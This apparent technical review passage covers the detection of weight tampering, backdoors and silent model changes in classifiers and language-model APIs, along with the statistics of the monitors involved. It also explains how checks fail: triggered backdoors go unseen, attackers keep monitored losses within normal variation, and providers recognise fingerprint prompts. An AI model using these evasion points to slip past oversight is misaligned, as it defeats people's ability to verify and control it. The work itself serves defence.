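The log probability test's advantage in AUC over the algebra questions is small compared with the uncertainty in both figures, but the algebra questions need labels and over 2,000 times as much compute. None of the altered models had bit flips. The closest alteration removed about one weight in a thousand, and the log probability test detected it with an AUC of at least 0.9. An attacker who changes one weight in several billion might shift the log probability by less than it normally fluctuates.

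Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 live endpoints (models offered by particular providers) for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. The number of false alarms is unknown because they had no independent record of when models had changed, and the providers that replied would not give details. In one case the probabilities stayed the same and only the decoded tokens changed, which they attribute to a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens.

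The test reacts to any systematic change in output, including one caused by a switch to different hardware. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He et al., 2024) instead presents a test that lets the auditor set how much change to tolerate and still controls the false alarm rate. It monitors qualities such as toxicity or translation performance, and needs hundreds of prompts.

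### Prompts on the border between two tokens

Most APIs do not return log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get around this with prompts for which two tokens are nearly tied for first place. The model turns its score $z_i$ for each token into a probability using a temperature T:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At a low temperature T, small differences in score become large differences in probability. Suppose T is 0.01 and two tokens have equal scores, so each appears half the time. If a weight change raises one score by 0.05, that token's probability becomes 99.3%. The same change would have no visible effect on a prompt where one token was already ahead by 2. Chauvin and colleagues prove that, as T approaches zero, the detectable signal grows without limit for prompts where the top tokens are tied and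 disappears for all other prompts.

A simple way to find such prompts is to send many short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that get different answers. This worked for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. Later checks send the chosen prompts again and compare the new answers with a stored sample of 50 per prompt.

Comparing only which tokens appear would cause many false alarms with few repetitions. If two tokens are still tied, three answers will all be the same 25% of the time, as if one token had dropped out, compared with 0.2% of the time for ten answers. Chauvin and colleagues use only three answers but average the difference in token frequencies over five prompts. On altered versions of nine models, this gave an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The older two-sample test reached 0.61 at a similar cost and 0.88 at $67 a year.

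A 23-day trial on 53 live endpoints detected eight lasting changes. In one of these, Together AI had replaced a Mistral model with a different one, which the provider's public changelog confirmed. A change had to last at least four days to count, which is a long wait for an operator worried about an attack.

Bit flips are also harder to detect when a provider runs many copies of a model, because a flip changes only one of them. If one of 50 copies is damaged and each request is equally likely to go to any copy, ten test requests have only an 18% chance of reaching the damaged one. The provider can avoid this by testing each copy directly.

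### Fingerprint prompts from the model's owner

The model's owner can use the weights to design more sensitive prompts. *ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) searches for prompts that produce large features just before the final layer. The reasoning matches the last-layer formula in BitShield, where a change in the final weights affects the scores more when those features are larger. For each prompt, ESF records the tokens that the intact model could plausibly produce at chosen positions, and a token outside this set raises an alarm. Bai and colleagues report detection rates of at least 99.2% with five prompts for fine-tuning, compression and backdoor injection.

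A provider might also change the temperature without touching the weights. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *RESF*, separate the two cases by using the fact that a new temperature only raises all the old probabilities to a common power and rescales them:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\beta}}$$

RESF raises an alarm if no value of β explains the observed tokens, or if tokens outside the recorded set appear too early. It reached up to 98.80% accuracy with five prompts in tests that included very light fine-tuning.

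RESF favors prompts with low entropy, so that an intact model nearly always gives the same token. Hu and colleagues claim that the chance of any other token is at most the entropy divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. That bound is wrong. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, the entropy is 0.325, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 the bound is 2.8%, but the chance of the less likely token is 10%. Their detector also controls false alarms by dividing a fixed false-alarm budget over successive queries.

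Unlike BitFlipScope, ESF and RESF can detect tampering in a live service. But the kinds of tampering named here, including a backdoor installed by fine-tuning, usually change many weights at once. High detection rates for those changes may not hold for a backdoor made with a single bit flip (see "Weight changes that ordinary inputs do not reveal").

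## Weight changes that ordinary inputs do not reveal

A checksum reads the stored weights directly. Every behavior check described so far measures them indirectly, through what the model does with particular inputs, and this sets a limit that no choice of threshold can remove. Let Q be the monitored quantity and A the set of values that raise an alarm, such as all losses above 2.6. Then

$$\text{false alarm rate} = P(Q \in A \mid \text{clean}), \qquad \text{detection rate} = P(Q \in A \mid \text{tampered})$$

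If a weight change does not alter the distribution of the monitored quantity Q on the monitor's data, the detection rate equals the false alarm rate for every alarm rule A. A monitor with a 1% false alarm rate then detects 1% of such changes. A stricter threshold that raises an alarm on half of all batches detects half of these changes, but it also flags half of the clean batches.

Chauvin and colleagues prove a graded version of this limit in their work on nearly tied prompts. For small weight changes and many samples, the best possible test with false alarm rate α has

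$$\text{detection rate} = P(Z > q_\alpha - r)$$

where Z is a standard normal variable, $q_\alpha$ is the value that Z exceeds with probability α, and r is the shift in the model's output relative to the sampling noise. With α at 1%, the detection rate is 75% for r = 3, 9% for r = 1 and 1% for r = 0.

Some weight changes do not change the network's output for any input. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes many stored numbers but not the function the network computes. A checksum would flag this harmless change, but a behavior check would not. The dangerous changes alter the model's answers only on inputs the monitor never receives.

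Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *TamperNN*, observed very small effects when they set a classifier's smallest weights to zero. With a cutoff of 0.003, accuracy on 10,000 handwritten digits stayed at 98.49%. They treat the original and altered models as indistinguishable on those images, but equal accuracy doesn't quite prove this, because a newly wrong answer can offset a newly right one. With a cutoff of 0.004, accuracy changed by 0.02 percentage points, but the classifier gave all of their specially selected test inputs the same labels as before.

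### Dilution in a batch

A weight change that affects only a few inputs can be hard to detect from the average loss. Suppose it raises the loss by 2 on 1% of incoming inputs and doesn't change the loss on the rest. The mean loss of a batch rises by 0.02 on average. A batch of 64 has a 0.99^64, or about 53%, chance of containing no affected inputs, in which case the monitor computes the same loss as it would for the clean model.

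More generally, if a change affects a share q of inputs and the batch size is n,

$$\text{detection rate} \le \text{false alarm rate} + 1-(1-q)^n$$

because the change can add an alarm only if the batch contains at least one affected input. The table applies this to batches of 64.

| Share of inputs affected | Average rise in batch loss | Batches with no affected input | Upper limit on detection rate at 1% false alarms |
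|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.1% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.02 | 53% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 0.002 | 94% | 7% |
| 0.01% | 0.0002 | 99.4% | 1.6% |

The actual detection rate is usually much lower than this limit. Suppose the loss on single inputs has a standard deviation of 0.8, so the mean loss of a clean batch varies by about 0.1. One affected input raises that mean by 0.03, which is well within normal variation. To detect the change in the second row 90% of the time with 1% false alarms, the operator would have to average the loss over about 21,000 inputs.

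Counting inputs with unusually high losses works better than averaging the losses. If the losses follow a bell curve, about 0.13% of clean inputs lie more than three standard deviations above the clean average, compared with 31% of affected inputs. The share of all inputs beyond that point rises from 0.13% to 0.44%, and about 4,000 inputs are enough to detect the change with the same error rates. BitShield and TERMon already check inputs one at a time. CFDR could do something similar with each image's term in its loss, although that term also depends on the other images in the batch.

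### Targeted and triggered changes

Observing more inputs helps detect tampering only if the tampering affects some of them. Hu and colleagues give the example of a face recognition model that works normally except that it identifies anyone wearing a particular style of glasses as one chosen person. Until someone wearing those glasses appears, none of the model's inputs are affected.

Even then, the monitor may not react. Both altered views of the photograph will usually show the glasses, so the encoder could give them similar features, and the contrastive loss would then be normal. The model may also be as confident in the planted answer as in a correct one, which would keep the output statistics in their usual range.

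A monitor often has the best chance of detecting an attack through its side effects. Le Merrer and Trédan tested a publicly available backdoor in a digit classifier. Accuracy fell from 93.97% to 93.40% in one version and 93.69% in another, yet the model's answer changed for about 5% of ordinary test images. Most of these changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another or offset each other. Comparing each answer with the clean model's answer was therefore far more sensitive than comparing accuracy, and it needs no correct labels. For new traffic, however, an operator can get the clean model's answers only by running a second, clean copy.

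A one-bit backdoor with an average accuracy loss of 0.0% probably has smaller side effects, though some answers may still have changed if newly correct ones offset newly wrong ones.

An attacker who knows which quantity is monitored can try to keep it within its normal variation between batches. Attackers who knew about BitShield's gradient check sometimes reduced accuracy without triggering it. But each added requirement leaves the attacker with fewer usable weight changes, so a monitor can make an attack harder even when it can't rule one out. Secret test inputs make it harder still, because the attacker can't check a planned change against them.

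### Markers near decision boundaries

When ordinary inputs reveal too little, the operator can test the model with inputs designed to expose weight changes. *VerIDeep* (2018) introduced "sensitive samples", which the model's owner designs so that changes in the weights strongly affect the output. The owner stores the correct outputs for these samples and later compares them with the deployed model's outputs.

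TamperNN needs only the predicted label. Its test inputs, called markers, lie close to a decision boundary, where two classes have nearly equal scores. If "dog" has a score of 5.00 and "cat" 4.98, a weight change that raises the score for "cat" by 0.05 changes the label. The same change would not alter the label of a typical photograph, where the scores might be 9 and 2.

Le Merrer and Trédan created markers in three ways:

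- They altered test images just enough to push a few of them across a boundary.
- They added small random changes to all the weights and kept the test images whose labels changed.
- They generated images of random black and white pixels, which requires no access to the model.

The last method works because training, including an attacker's retraining, gives the model little reason to keep its answers stable on meaningless images.

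Researchers tested markers on three digit classifiers after reducing the precision of the weights, removing small weights, retraining briefly or embedding a watermark. In every case, fewer than 2% of ordinary test images changed label. Slightly altered images were the most effective markers on average, and up to 86% of them changed label in one network. On the backdoored classifier, about 45% of the random-pixel markers changed label.

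If each marker changes label with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of s markers does so is

$$c = 1-(1-p)^s$$

The dilution formula also applies here, but the operator can raise p, the chance that a single input reveals the change, by choosing the inputs. A 99% chance of detection takes about 460 inputs if p is 1%, but seven if p is 50%. For the backdoored classifier, ten random-pixel images would give a 99.8% chance of detection, compared with 42% for ten ordinary images. These figures assume that each input detects the change independently, which is optimistic because markers made in the same way may all miss the same change.

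Le Merrer and Trédan also removed small weights from five large image classifiers. Markers chosen by randomly altering weights changed label up to 15 times as often as ordinary images, but the smallest alteration affected neither group. With two chosen inputs, a later method, *PublicCheck* (2022), detected 98% of compressed CIFAR-10 models, compared with about 84% for two sensitive samples and less than 10% for two random training images.

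Most of these methods require full access to the model to create the inputs. *Michscan* (2025) adds that inputs near a boundary may leak details of the model to whoever runs the test. Neither point matters much to an operator who owns the model and tests it privately.

### A single test input for faulty hardware

*Few-Shot Testing* (Ahmed and Tahoori, 2024) reduces the test to one input and one number. It is designed for memristor chips, which store weights as electrical resistances and use them directly in calculations. Manufacturing defects, temperature and wear can change these resistances.

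Ahmed and Tahoori noticed that the class scores usually spread further apart as more weights change, so they search for an input that gives the intact model nearly equal scores for all classes. The device runs this input from time to time and raises an alarm if the standard deviation of the scores exceeds a threshold. Ahmed and Tahoori call the input a Bayesian test vector because the search gives each pixel a mean and a variance instead of one value. For models with ten or more outputs, a single image drawn from these distributions is enough, so the device can store just that image.

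Simulations covered random bit flips and other hardware faults in ten networks with up to 201 layers, with 1,000 runs per setting. The test detected every fault that reduced accuracy by 1% to 2%, but missed up to 5% of faults that reduced it by 0.5% or less. It also detected fewer faults when the damage was confined to a small part of the network. With random noise in 10% of the layers of a ResNet-20, it detected 88.8%.

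These figures don't come with a false alarm rate. Ahmed and Tahoori recommend setting the threshold at the intact model's standard deviation, but their formula counts any value at or above the threshold as a detection, so taken literally it would flag the intact model too.

The tests did not include deliberate attacks. The standard deviation ignores which score belongs to which class, so the swap of "dog" and "truck" weights that CFDR misses would not change it. Storing the predicted label of one ordinary dog photograph would be enough to catch that swap.

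### Newer ways of choosing inputs

Researchers have since looked for test inputs that are more sensitive to weight changes. *SDBF*, a 2025 method for image classifiers, places its test inputs at steep decision boundaries, where the scores are large and nearly equal. Like TamperNN, it uses only the predicted label.

Chauvin and colleagues apply the boundary idea to language models by using prompts that leave two tokens, rather than two classes, nearly tied. Even at very low temperatures, such a prompt cannot reveal a small change that shifts the tied tokens' scores equally, because the tie remains. A random continuous change has zero probability of shifting both scores equally, but an attacker doesn't choose changes at random. Using several prompts helps because the attacker would have to preserve all the ties at once.

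Bai and colleagues detected backdoors and other changes with fingerprint prompts, but no one appears to have run a comparable test on backdoors made by flipping a single bit.

### Stored outputs against live data

Instead of computing a loss on live data, an operator can test the model on a stored input whose correct output is known. This check works with an existing model, is unaffected by input shift, and can reveal a tampered classifier layer. Le Merrer and Trédan argue that it also rules out false alarms, because the owner knows the intact model's output. That holds only if the model always gives the same output for the same input.

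On shared servers, the same input often doesn't produce exactly the same output, even when the weights haven't changed. Other requests in the batch can affect the result, and Chauvin and colleagues point out that successive requests may go to different GPUs. The differences are tiny, but they are most likely to change the labels of marker inputs near a decision boundary. An operator can avoid most of this variation by running the test input alone on a known device.

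Authorized updates also make stored outputs obsolete. This is a weak reason to prefer a live loss, because its reference value also needs replacing after an update. The problem matters more to outside users, who don't know when updates happen. Chauvin and colleagues found an average of 0.86 suspected changes per live endpoint per year. An outside user would therefore see occasional mismatches and could not tell whether the provider had authorized the change.

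A stronger argument for monitoring live data is that some faults affect only part of the traffic. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's serving infrastructure degraded Claude's responses and went undetected for weeks. At their peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to Chauvin and colleagues. If a test request was as likely to be affected as any other, a single test request would have had an 84% chance of missing the fault, and ten would have had a 17% chance. A monitor on all live requests would have covered the affected ones, although its loss might not have changed.

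### When the attacker recognizes the test

Stored inputs also fail if whoever serves the model recognizes them and answers them with an unmodified copy. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, show that making test inputs more sensitive makes this easier. Let Δ be the difference between test inputs and ordinary inputs in how often tampering changes their labels. They prove that the best possible method of telling the two kinds apart has an accuracy of at least

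$$\frac{1+\Delta}{2}$$

averaged equally over both kinds. For SDBF, Δ was about 0.42, which gives at least 71%. Recognition was much more accurate than this in practice, because the methods for generating test inputs also left other traces in them.

Hoque and colleagues tested five methods on 270 modified image classifiers. When the provider did not try to conceal the changes, the labels changed for 49% of SDBF's inputs, 29% of PublicCheck's and 7% of ordinary images. They then calculated how many queries an owner would need for a 95% chance of seeing ten changed labels if the provider knew the owner's method and concealed the changes from it. Ordinary images needed 221 queries, PublicCheck 4,082 and SDBF at least 708,000. PublicCheck needed fewer queries than ordinary images, 66, only when the provider had prepared for a different method.

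Test inputs designed to be harder to recognize changed label only 7.2% of the time and needed 216 queries, almost the same as ordinary images.

This result concerns a dishonest provider, or an intruder who controls the serving software. Someone who can only flip a few bits in the weights cannot treat test inputs differently from other inputs. A monitor on live data has no separate test inputs to recognize, which is an advantage against a provider who wants to serve users a modified model. But if the provider's own machine computes the loss, the provider could report a false value.

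An outside owner could instead send ordinary images and compare the labels with stored ones. If the intact model is deterministic, one changed label is enough to detect a modification. If 7% of labels change, about 42 images give a 95% chance of seeing a changed label. But 7% is an average over six kinds of modification, including compression of the whole network. For a backdoor that changed the label of one ordinary image in a thousand, the owner would need about 3,000 images for the same chance.

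## Thresholds, false alarms and changed inputs

Testing the network on a stored image with a known answer gives a pass or fail. A loss computed on live data is harder to interpret because it varies from batch to batch even when the weights are intact. The operator has to decide how large a deviation justifies an alarm, and then find out whether the weights or the inputs caused the deviation.

### How the threshold sets both error rates

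Suppose CFDR's loss per pair averages 3.04 on clean batches and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. A threshold of 3.34 is then three standard deviations above the average, and 0.135% of clean batches exceed it. At one check a minute, this produces about two false alarms a day.

Averaging several batches reduces this random variation. If σ is the standard deviation for one batch, the average of m independent batches has a standard deviation of σ/√m. For a threshold δ and tampering that raises the average loss by r,

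$$\text{false alarm rate} = P\!\left(Z > \frac{\delta\sqrt m}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{detection rate} = P\!\left(Z > \frac{(\delta - r)\sqrt m}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Z is a standard normal variable. With four batches the standard deviation is 0.05, so the same threshold is six standard deviations away and the false alarm rate falls to about one in a billion. The table gives the share of checks that raise an alarm.

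| Rise in average loss | One batch, threshold 0.3 | Four batches, threshold 0.3 | Four batches, threshold 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean model) | 0.135% | 0.0000001% | 0.135% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 0.003% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 16% | 2.3% | 84% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 0.4 | 84% | 98% | over 99.9% |

If the threshold stays the same, averaging makes the monitor worse at detecting any rise smaller than the threshold, so the operator should lower it as well. With four batches and a threshold of 0.2, the false alarm rate would be 0.003% and the monitor would still detect 98% of rises of 0.3, but it would make a decision every four minutes instead of every minute. A lower threshold helps only if the missed attacks lie just below the old one, and removing BitShield's margin caught no additional attacks.

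When a loss is computed separately on each input, using one batch of 256 works as well as averaging the loss over four batches of 64. CFDR's loss also depends on the batch size, so a larger batch would need a new reference value.

The one-in-a-billion figure assumes that batches are independent and that their losses follow a normal distribution. Real traffic may not satisfy either assumption. A camera pointed at one scene produces batches that resemble each other. If every pair among the four batches has a correlation of 0.5, the average has a standard deviation of 0.079 and the false alarm rate is about one in 13,500. Extreme losses may also be more common than under a normal distribution. Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance, allows up to 10% of single batches to lie at least three standard deviations above the mean.

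### Why most alarms are false when tampering is rare

Most alarms can be false even when the false alarm rate is low. Suppose one check in a million is run on a tampered model, and the monitor always detects tampering. A million single-batch checks would produce one real alarm and about 1,350 false ones, so fewer than 0.1% of alarms would be real. An operator who spent ten minutes on each alarm would work 225 hours over almost two years to find one attack.

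A changed weight stays changed, so repeating the check can help confirm an alarm. Each further alarm on an independent batch multiplies the odds of tampering by the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate, which is about 740 here. After two alarms in a row, the probability of tampering is 35%, and after three it is 99.8%.

This calculation works only if false alarms are independent. Fog in front of a camera can cause false alarms in several consecutive batches, so three alarms in a row would be strong evidence that something had changed, but not that the weights had.

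### How many clean checks a low rate requires

An operator can estimate the false alarm rate by running the monitor on a model known to be clean. If the true rate is p per check, the chance of no alarm in N independent checks is (1 − p)^N. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/N, a result known as the rule of three. A thousand checks without an alarm are therefore compatible with a rate of 0.3%, or about four false alarms a day at one check a minute.

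The CFDR tests are even weaker evidence of a low false-alarm rate. Wang and colleagues sampled 1,000 clean losses, but the 10,000 test images fill only 156 separate batches of 64. Even if none of those batches had exceeded the threshold, the rule of three would allow a false-alarm rate of up to 1.9%, or 28 false alarms a day.

The operator would need about 130,000 alarm-free checks, or three months of clean traffic, to show that false alarms occur less than once a month. Showing a rate below one in a billion would take three billion alarm-free checks. Nobody can test such a claim directly, so it depends on an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

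### Counting flags and adding up small deviations

TERMon combines successive checks through its rule of two flags in three inferences. If p is the probability of a flag on any one inference, independently of the others, a window of three raises an alarm with probability

$$P_{\text{window}} = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

For the clean model, p is 1.03% and the formula gives about 0.03%. The least-flagged damaged model is flagged on 66.5% of inferences, and Sateesan and Dushku calculate that the rule would detect it within twelve inferences at least 99% of the time.

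Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.03%, a device that classifies one image a second would have about 18 false alarms a day. Sateesan and Dushku suggest that a stricter rule may be preferable, such as four flags in six. That rule would produce one false alarm in 9.2 million inferences, or about one every 106 days on the same device, and would detect the least-flagged damaged model within twelve inferences 93.6% of the time.

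These figures also hold only if flags are independent. If one flagged image made the next one 50% likely to be flagged, as might happen during an odd scene in a video, about 0.5% of inferences would start a pair of consecutive flags. Sateesan and Dushku therefore call for tests on clean data in its original order.

Counting flags ignores deviations below the threshold, although many small ones in the same direction can be strong evidence. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds them up:

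$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - \mu - k)$$

Here $x_t$ is the latest loss, μ is the clean average and k is an allowance that keeps the sum near zero on a clean model. The monitor raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a limit h.

With k = 0.05 and h = 0.48 in the running example, if tampering raises the average loss by 0.1, each batch adds 0.05 on average to the cumulative sum and the alarm comes after about ten checks. With the single-batch threshold of 0.3, it would take 44 checks. Both rules raise a false alarm roughly once in 750 checks.

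### Why repeated tests need a different guarantee

A test with a small error rate becomes unreliable if the operator runs it again after every new observation. With a false alarm rate of 0.135% per check, the chance of at least one false alarm passes 50% after 513 checks, or in under nine hours at one check a minute.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured this effect in systems where one language model grades another's output. A common practice is to repeat a test with a 5% error rate on a moving window whenever a new score arrives. This raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. A Page–Hinkley detector, a variant of CUSUM, stayed within its false alarm budget but detected one real change in the grading model only 8% of the time. It also needed separate clean streams for calibration.

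More sophisticated window methods have a similar weakness. ADWIN, a standard detector that adjusts its window length, limits false alarms within one window. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) points out that this limit does not extend to a whole stream, because the number of tests keeps growing.

CUSUM normally controls the average time until a false alarm, but one will eventually occur. Some newer tests offer the stronger guarantee that the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, however long the monitor runs. They do this by treating monitoring as a betting game.

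The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the losses have changed. The odds are fair if nothing has changed, so the money should not grow systematically. By Ville's inequality, the chance that a player in a fair game ever turns one unit into 100 is at most 1%. The monitor can therefore check its money after every batch and raise an alarm at 100 units, with at most a 1% chance of a false alarm over the whole run.

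Many earlier betting tests compared each new value with all the values before it. Losses recorded after tampering therefore entered the comparison set and made later ones look normal. *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by keeping the reference data fixed. An operator who continually updated CFDR's reference value from live traffic would have the same problem.

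### A betting test step by step

If the clean losses recorded in a fixed reference set happen to be low, ordinary losses will look high forever, and bets on high losses will win even though nothing has changed. Shaer and colleagues apply a penalty to each bet to account for this error. Kuang and Xia (2026) instead calculate the exact odds in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*.

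The operator first records n losses on the clean model. These divide the number line into n + 1 slots, and each live loss falls into one of them. If nothing has changed, the next loss is equally likely to fall into any gap between all the losses seen so far, both recorded and live. At check t there are n + t such gaps. A slot that already contains N live losses is divided into N + 1 gaps, so

$$P(\text{next loss falls in slot } j) = \frac{1+N_j}{n+t}$$

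Let $u_t$ be the position of the new loss, from 0 if it is below every recorded loss to 1 if it is above all of them. The payoff $Z_t$ is $u_t$ minus its expected value under these odds. The wealth then changes by

$$M_t = M_{t-1}(1+\lambda_t Z_t)$$

where the bet $\lambda_t$ is between −1 and 1. A positive bet wins when losses are high and a negative one wins when they are low. The monitor must choose $\lambda_t$ before it sees the new loss. It starts at zero and moves the bet in the direction that would have won so far, using a standard learning rule called Online Newton Step. The alarm comes when $M_t$ reaches 1/α.

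The table follows an invented case with only three recorded losses, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2, and four live losses that are all above 3.2.

| Check | Chance of the top slot beforehand | Payoff | Bet | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2/5 | 0.40 | 1 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 3/6 | 0.33 | 1 | 1.87 |
| 4 | 4/7 | 0.29 | 1 | 2.40 |

The payoff shrinks because each high loss makes it more plausible that the three recorded losses were unusually low. Kuang and Xia prove that when the number of recorded values is fixed, this kind of uncertainty limits the power of every test that makes no assumption about the distribution.

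With 1,000 recorded losses, the payoff shrinks much more slowly, and thirteen live losses in a row above the recorded maximum would take the wealth past 100. This is slow for a collapsed model, which an ordinary threshold would flag on the first batch. The test uses only the order of the losses, so a loss of 300 counts no more than one just above the recorded maximum. An operator could also run a very high ordinary threshold to catch collapse at once.

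Bets on position can also miss damage that makes some batch losses unusually high and others unusually low, because the payoffs cancel. Kuang and Xia therefore add a second version that bets on how far a batch loss is from the middle of the recorded losses. The monitor can run both versions and average their wealth. The average keeps the same false alarm limit and is always at least half the wealth of the better version.

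The guarantee averages over the choice of recorded losses, so an operator with an unlucky set may face a false-alarm risk above α. It also applies to each monitor separately, so a fleet of 1,000 devices, each with a 1% limit, could have up to ten false alarms on average over its lifetime.

### The delay that the guarantee costs

A false-alarm limit that holds forever makes detection slower. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) measured the delay with simulated scores that rose by one standard deviation, equivalent to 0.1 in the running example. At α = 5%, the method of Shaer and colleagues took a median of 24 checks to detect a change that came immediately, and 216 to detect one that came after 4,000 clean observations. The second delay was longer because the monitor had lost money betting on a change during the clean period and had to win it back.

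Liu and colleagues reduce this loss by dividing the initial unit of wealth among many bettors, one starting at each check. No bettor risks its share before it starts, so the bettor that starts just after the change has lost nothing. After 4,000 clean observations, this method detected 90% of the changes within 72 checks, compared with 245 for the older method.

Some growth in the delay is unavoidable. Liu and colleagues prove that any test with a lifetime false alarm limit must require more evidence to raise an alarm as time passes, at a rate proportional to the logarithm of the elapsed time. An operator who can accept a false alarm every few months may therefore prefer CUSUM, particularly if the clean distribution is well known.

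### Changed inputs raise the loss too

These methods limit false alarms caused by chance. They all assume that clean losses keep coming from the same distribution, and input shift breaks that assumption.

Suppose new traffic raises the average loss by 0.2 while the weights stay intact. With single batches and a threshold of 0.3, the false alarm rate rises from 0.135% to 16%, or about 229 alarms a day. With four-batch averages and a threshold of 0.15, 84% of checks raise an alarm. Averaging reduces random variation, so it makes the monitor more sensitive to any lasting change in loss, whether tampered weights or new traffic caused it.

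TERMon's results show how similar the two kinds can look. The table gives the average wait for two flags in three inferences, calculated from the share of inferences that Sateesan and Dushku found flagged and assuming that flags are independent.

| Model and images | Inferences flagged | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model, ordinary images | 1.03% | about 4,800 inferences |
| Clean model, house numbers | 13.6% | 36 |
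| Clean model, severe loss of contrast | 76.2% | 2.7 |
| Least-flagged damaged model, ordinary images | 66.5% | 3.2 |

An intact model with a badly set camera would therefore raise an alarm about as quickly as a model that had lost 49.6 percentage points of accuracy.

Liu and colleagues also tested their method on an intact ImageNet classifier, monitoring the entropy of its output. After 8,000 clean images they switched to heavily corrupted ones, and the monitor detected 82% of these changes within 100 images. They wanted to detect changed inputs, but these detections would all be false alarms for an operator looking for tampered weights.

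### DRAM and the masked-autoencoder loss

*Test-time Detection and Repair of Adversarial Samples via Masked Autoencoder* (Tsai, Chao and colleagues, 2023) presents DRAM, a method that uses a rise in a self-supervised loss to detect adversarial images. DRAM assumes that the classifier's weights are intact.

A masked autoencoder is a network that reconstructs hidden patches of an image. Its loss is the squared difference between the original patches and the reconstruction, so it can be computed without labels. Tsai and colleagues trained it on about a million unaltered ImageNet photographs. Altered photographs tend to have higher losses, so DRAM compares their losses with those of clean images using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

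They also applied the same test to a SimCLR contrastive loss, the type CFDR uses, and to the loss of a network that predicts how far an image has been rotated. The table gives detection rates at a 20% false alarm rate. The first row averages all eight attacks tested, and the other rows show two of them.

| Attack | Masked autoencoder | Rotation | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight attacks | 82% | 74% | 52% |
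| FGSM, larger changes | 97% | 84% | 41% |
| C&W | 57% | 35% | 40% |

At one check a minute, a 20% false alarm rate would mean 288 false alarms a day, so these settings are far too loose for a tamper alarm. But the results show that a contrastive loss can rise even when the weights haven't changed. Someone who sent enough altered images to a CFDR-protected classifier might be able to trigger false alarms, or lead the operator to ignore real ones.

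The size of the rise in the autoencoder's loss is a poor guide to how much accuracy has fallen. In the repair tests, the C&W attack left an ordinary ResNet-50 with 0.84% accuracy, while FGSM with the larger changes left it with 8.55% or less. Yet DRAM detected FGSM much more often. The autoencoder never receives the classifier's prediction, so its loss probably reflects how unusual the pixels are more than how badly the classifier performs on them.

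No published study appears to examine how CFDR's loss and accuracy change together under ordinary input shift, such as new cameras or changing weather. The earlier finding that fog can halve SimCLR's accuracy suggests that the encoder's features also change, but it does not show how much the loss would rise.

Other monitors try to estimate performance more directly. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) describes 2024 work that uses a learned estimate of the model's errors in place of labels. Such an estimate could help separate harmful from harmless input shifts, but if it was trained on the intact model's errors, it might miss the different errors a tampered model makes.

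### Telling changed weights from changed inputs

After an alarm, the operator can hold either the inputs or the weights constant and check whether the difference remains. The operator can also monitor the inputs with a method that does not depend on the suspect weights. The table shows the result each method should give in four situations.

| Cause of the alarm | Fixed batch, current model | Same live batch, clean copy | Separate input monitor |
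|---|---|---|---|
| Broad weight damage | Loss differs from record | Results differ | Normal |
| Weight damage affecting only some live inputs | May look normal | Results differ on affected inputs | Normal |
| Changed inputs, intact weights | Loss matches record | Results match | Abnormal, if it responds to this change |
| Both | Differs if the damage affects the batch | Results differ | Abnormal, if it responds to this change |

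#### Rerunning a fixed batch

The operator stores a batch of inputs and the clean model's loss on it, then reruns the batch after an alarm. For CFDR, the stored data must include the altered views, because new random crops would change the loss. With everything else fixed, a clear difference in loss points to a change in the weights, the code or the hardware.

Li uses this idea to find out whether an alarm comes from a worse product or from a changed grading model. Li keeps a fixed set of examples, called anchors, with permanent human scores. The current grading model scores one anchor at regular intervals, and a betting test monitors the gap between its scores and the human ones. A change in the product cannot affect the anchors, so Li concludes that the grading model changed if the anchor test raises an alarm before the main monitor does, or within a set number of items afterwards.

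In one test, Li replaced the grading model with a different version, and the method identified the cause in all 60 runs. When Li gave the grading model stricter instructions, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs, and it was right in all 240 runs when Li repeated this test with text summaries. The method gives the wrong verdict if the main alarm comes long before enough anchors have been scored.

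To detect tampering, the clean model's stored outputs could probably replace the human scores, so the check would need no labels. The method still assumes that the stored batch and its recorded loss are safe from the attacker, that repeated runs give nearly the same results, and that every authorized update comes with a new record.

The fixed-batch test's most important assumption is that damage to the model changes its outputs on the stored inputs. A changed result is strong evidence that the model has changed, but an unchanged result does not prove that a change in the live inputs caused the alarm. As with any test that uses stored outputs, a backdoor can leave the outputs on the batch unchanged.

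#### Running the same batch through a clean copy

The operator can also save the live batch that caused the alarm and run it through a protected copy of the original model, using the same altered views. Both models see the same fog or the same unfamiliar text, so any effect of the inputs appears in both losses. If ℓ is the loss on batch x, w the current weights and w₀ the clean ones, the comparison is

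$$d = \ell(x, w) - \ell(x, w_0)$$

If the weights are identical and the arithmetic is repeatable, d is zero for every batch, so the comparison removes ordinary batch variation as well as input shift. A rise of 0.02 would be too small to notice against batch variation with a standard deviation of 0.1, but it could stand out in d.

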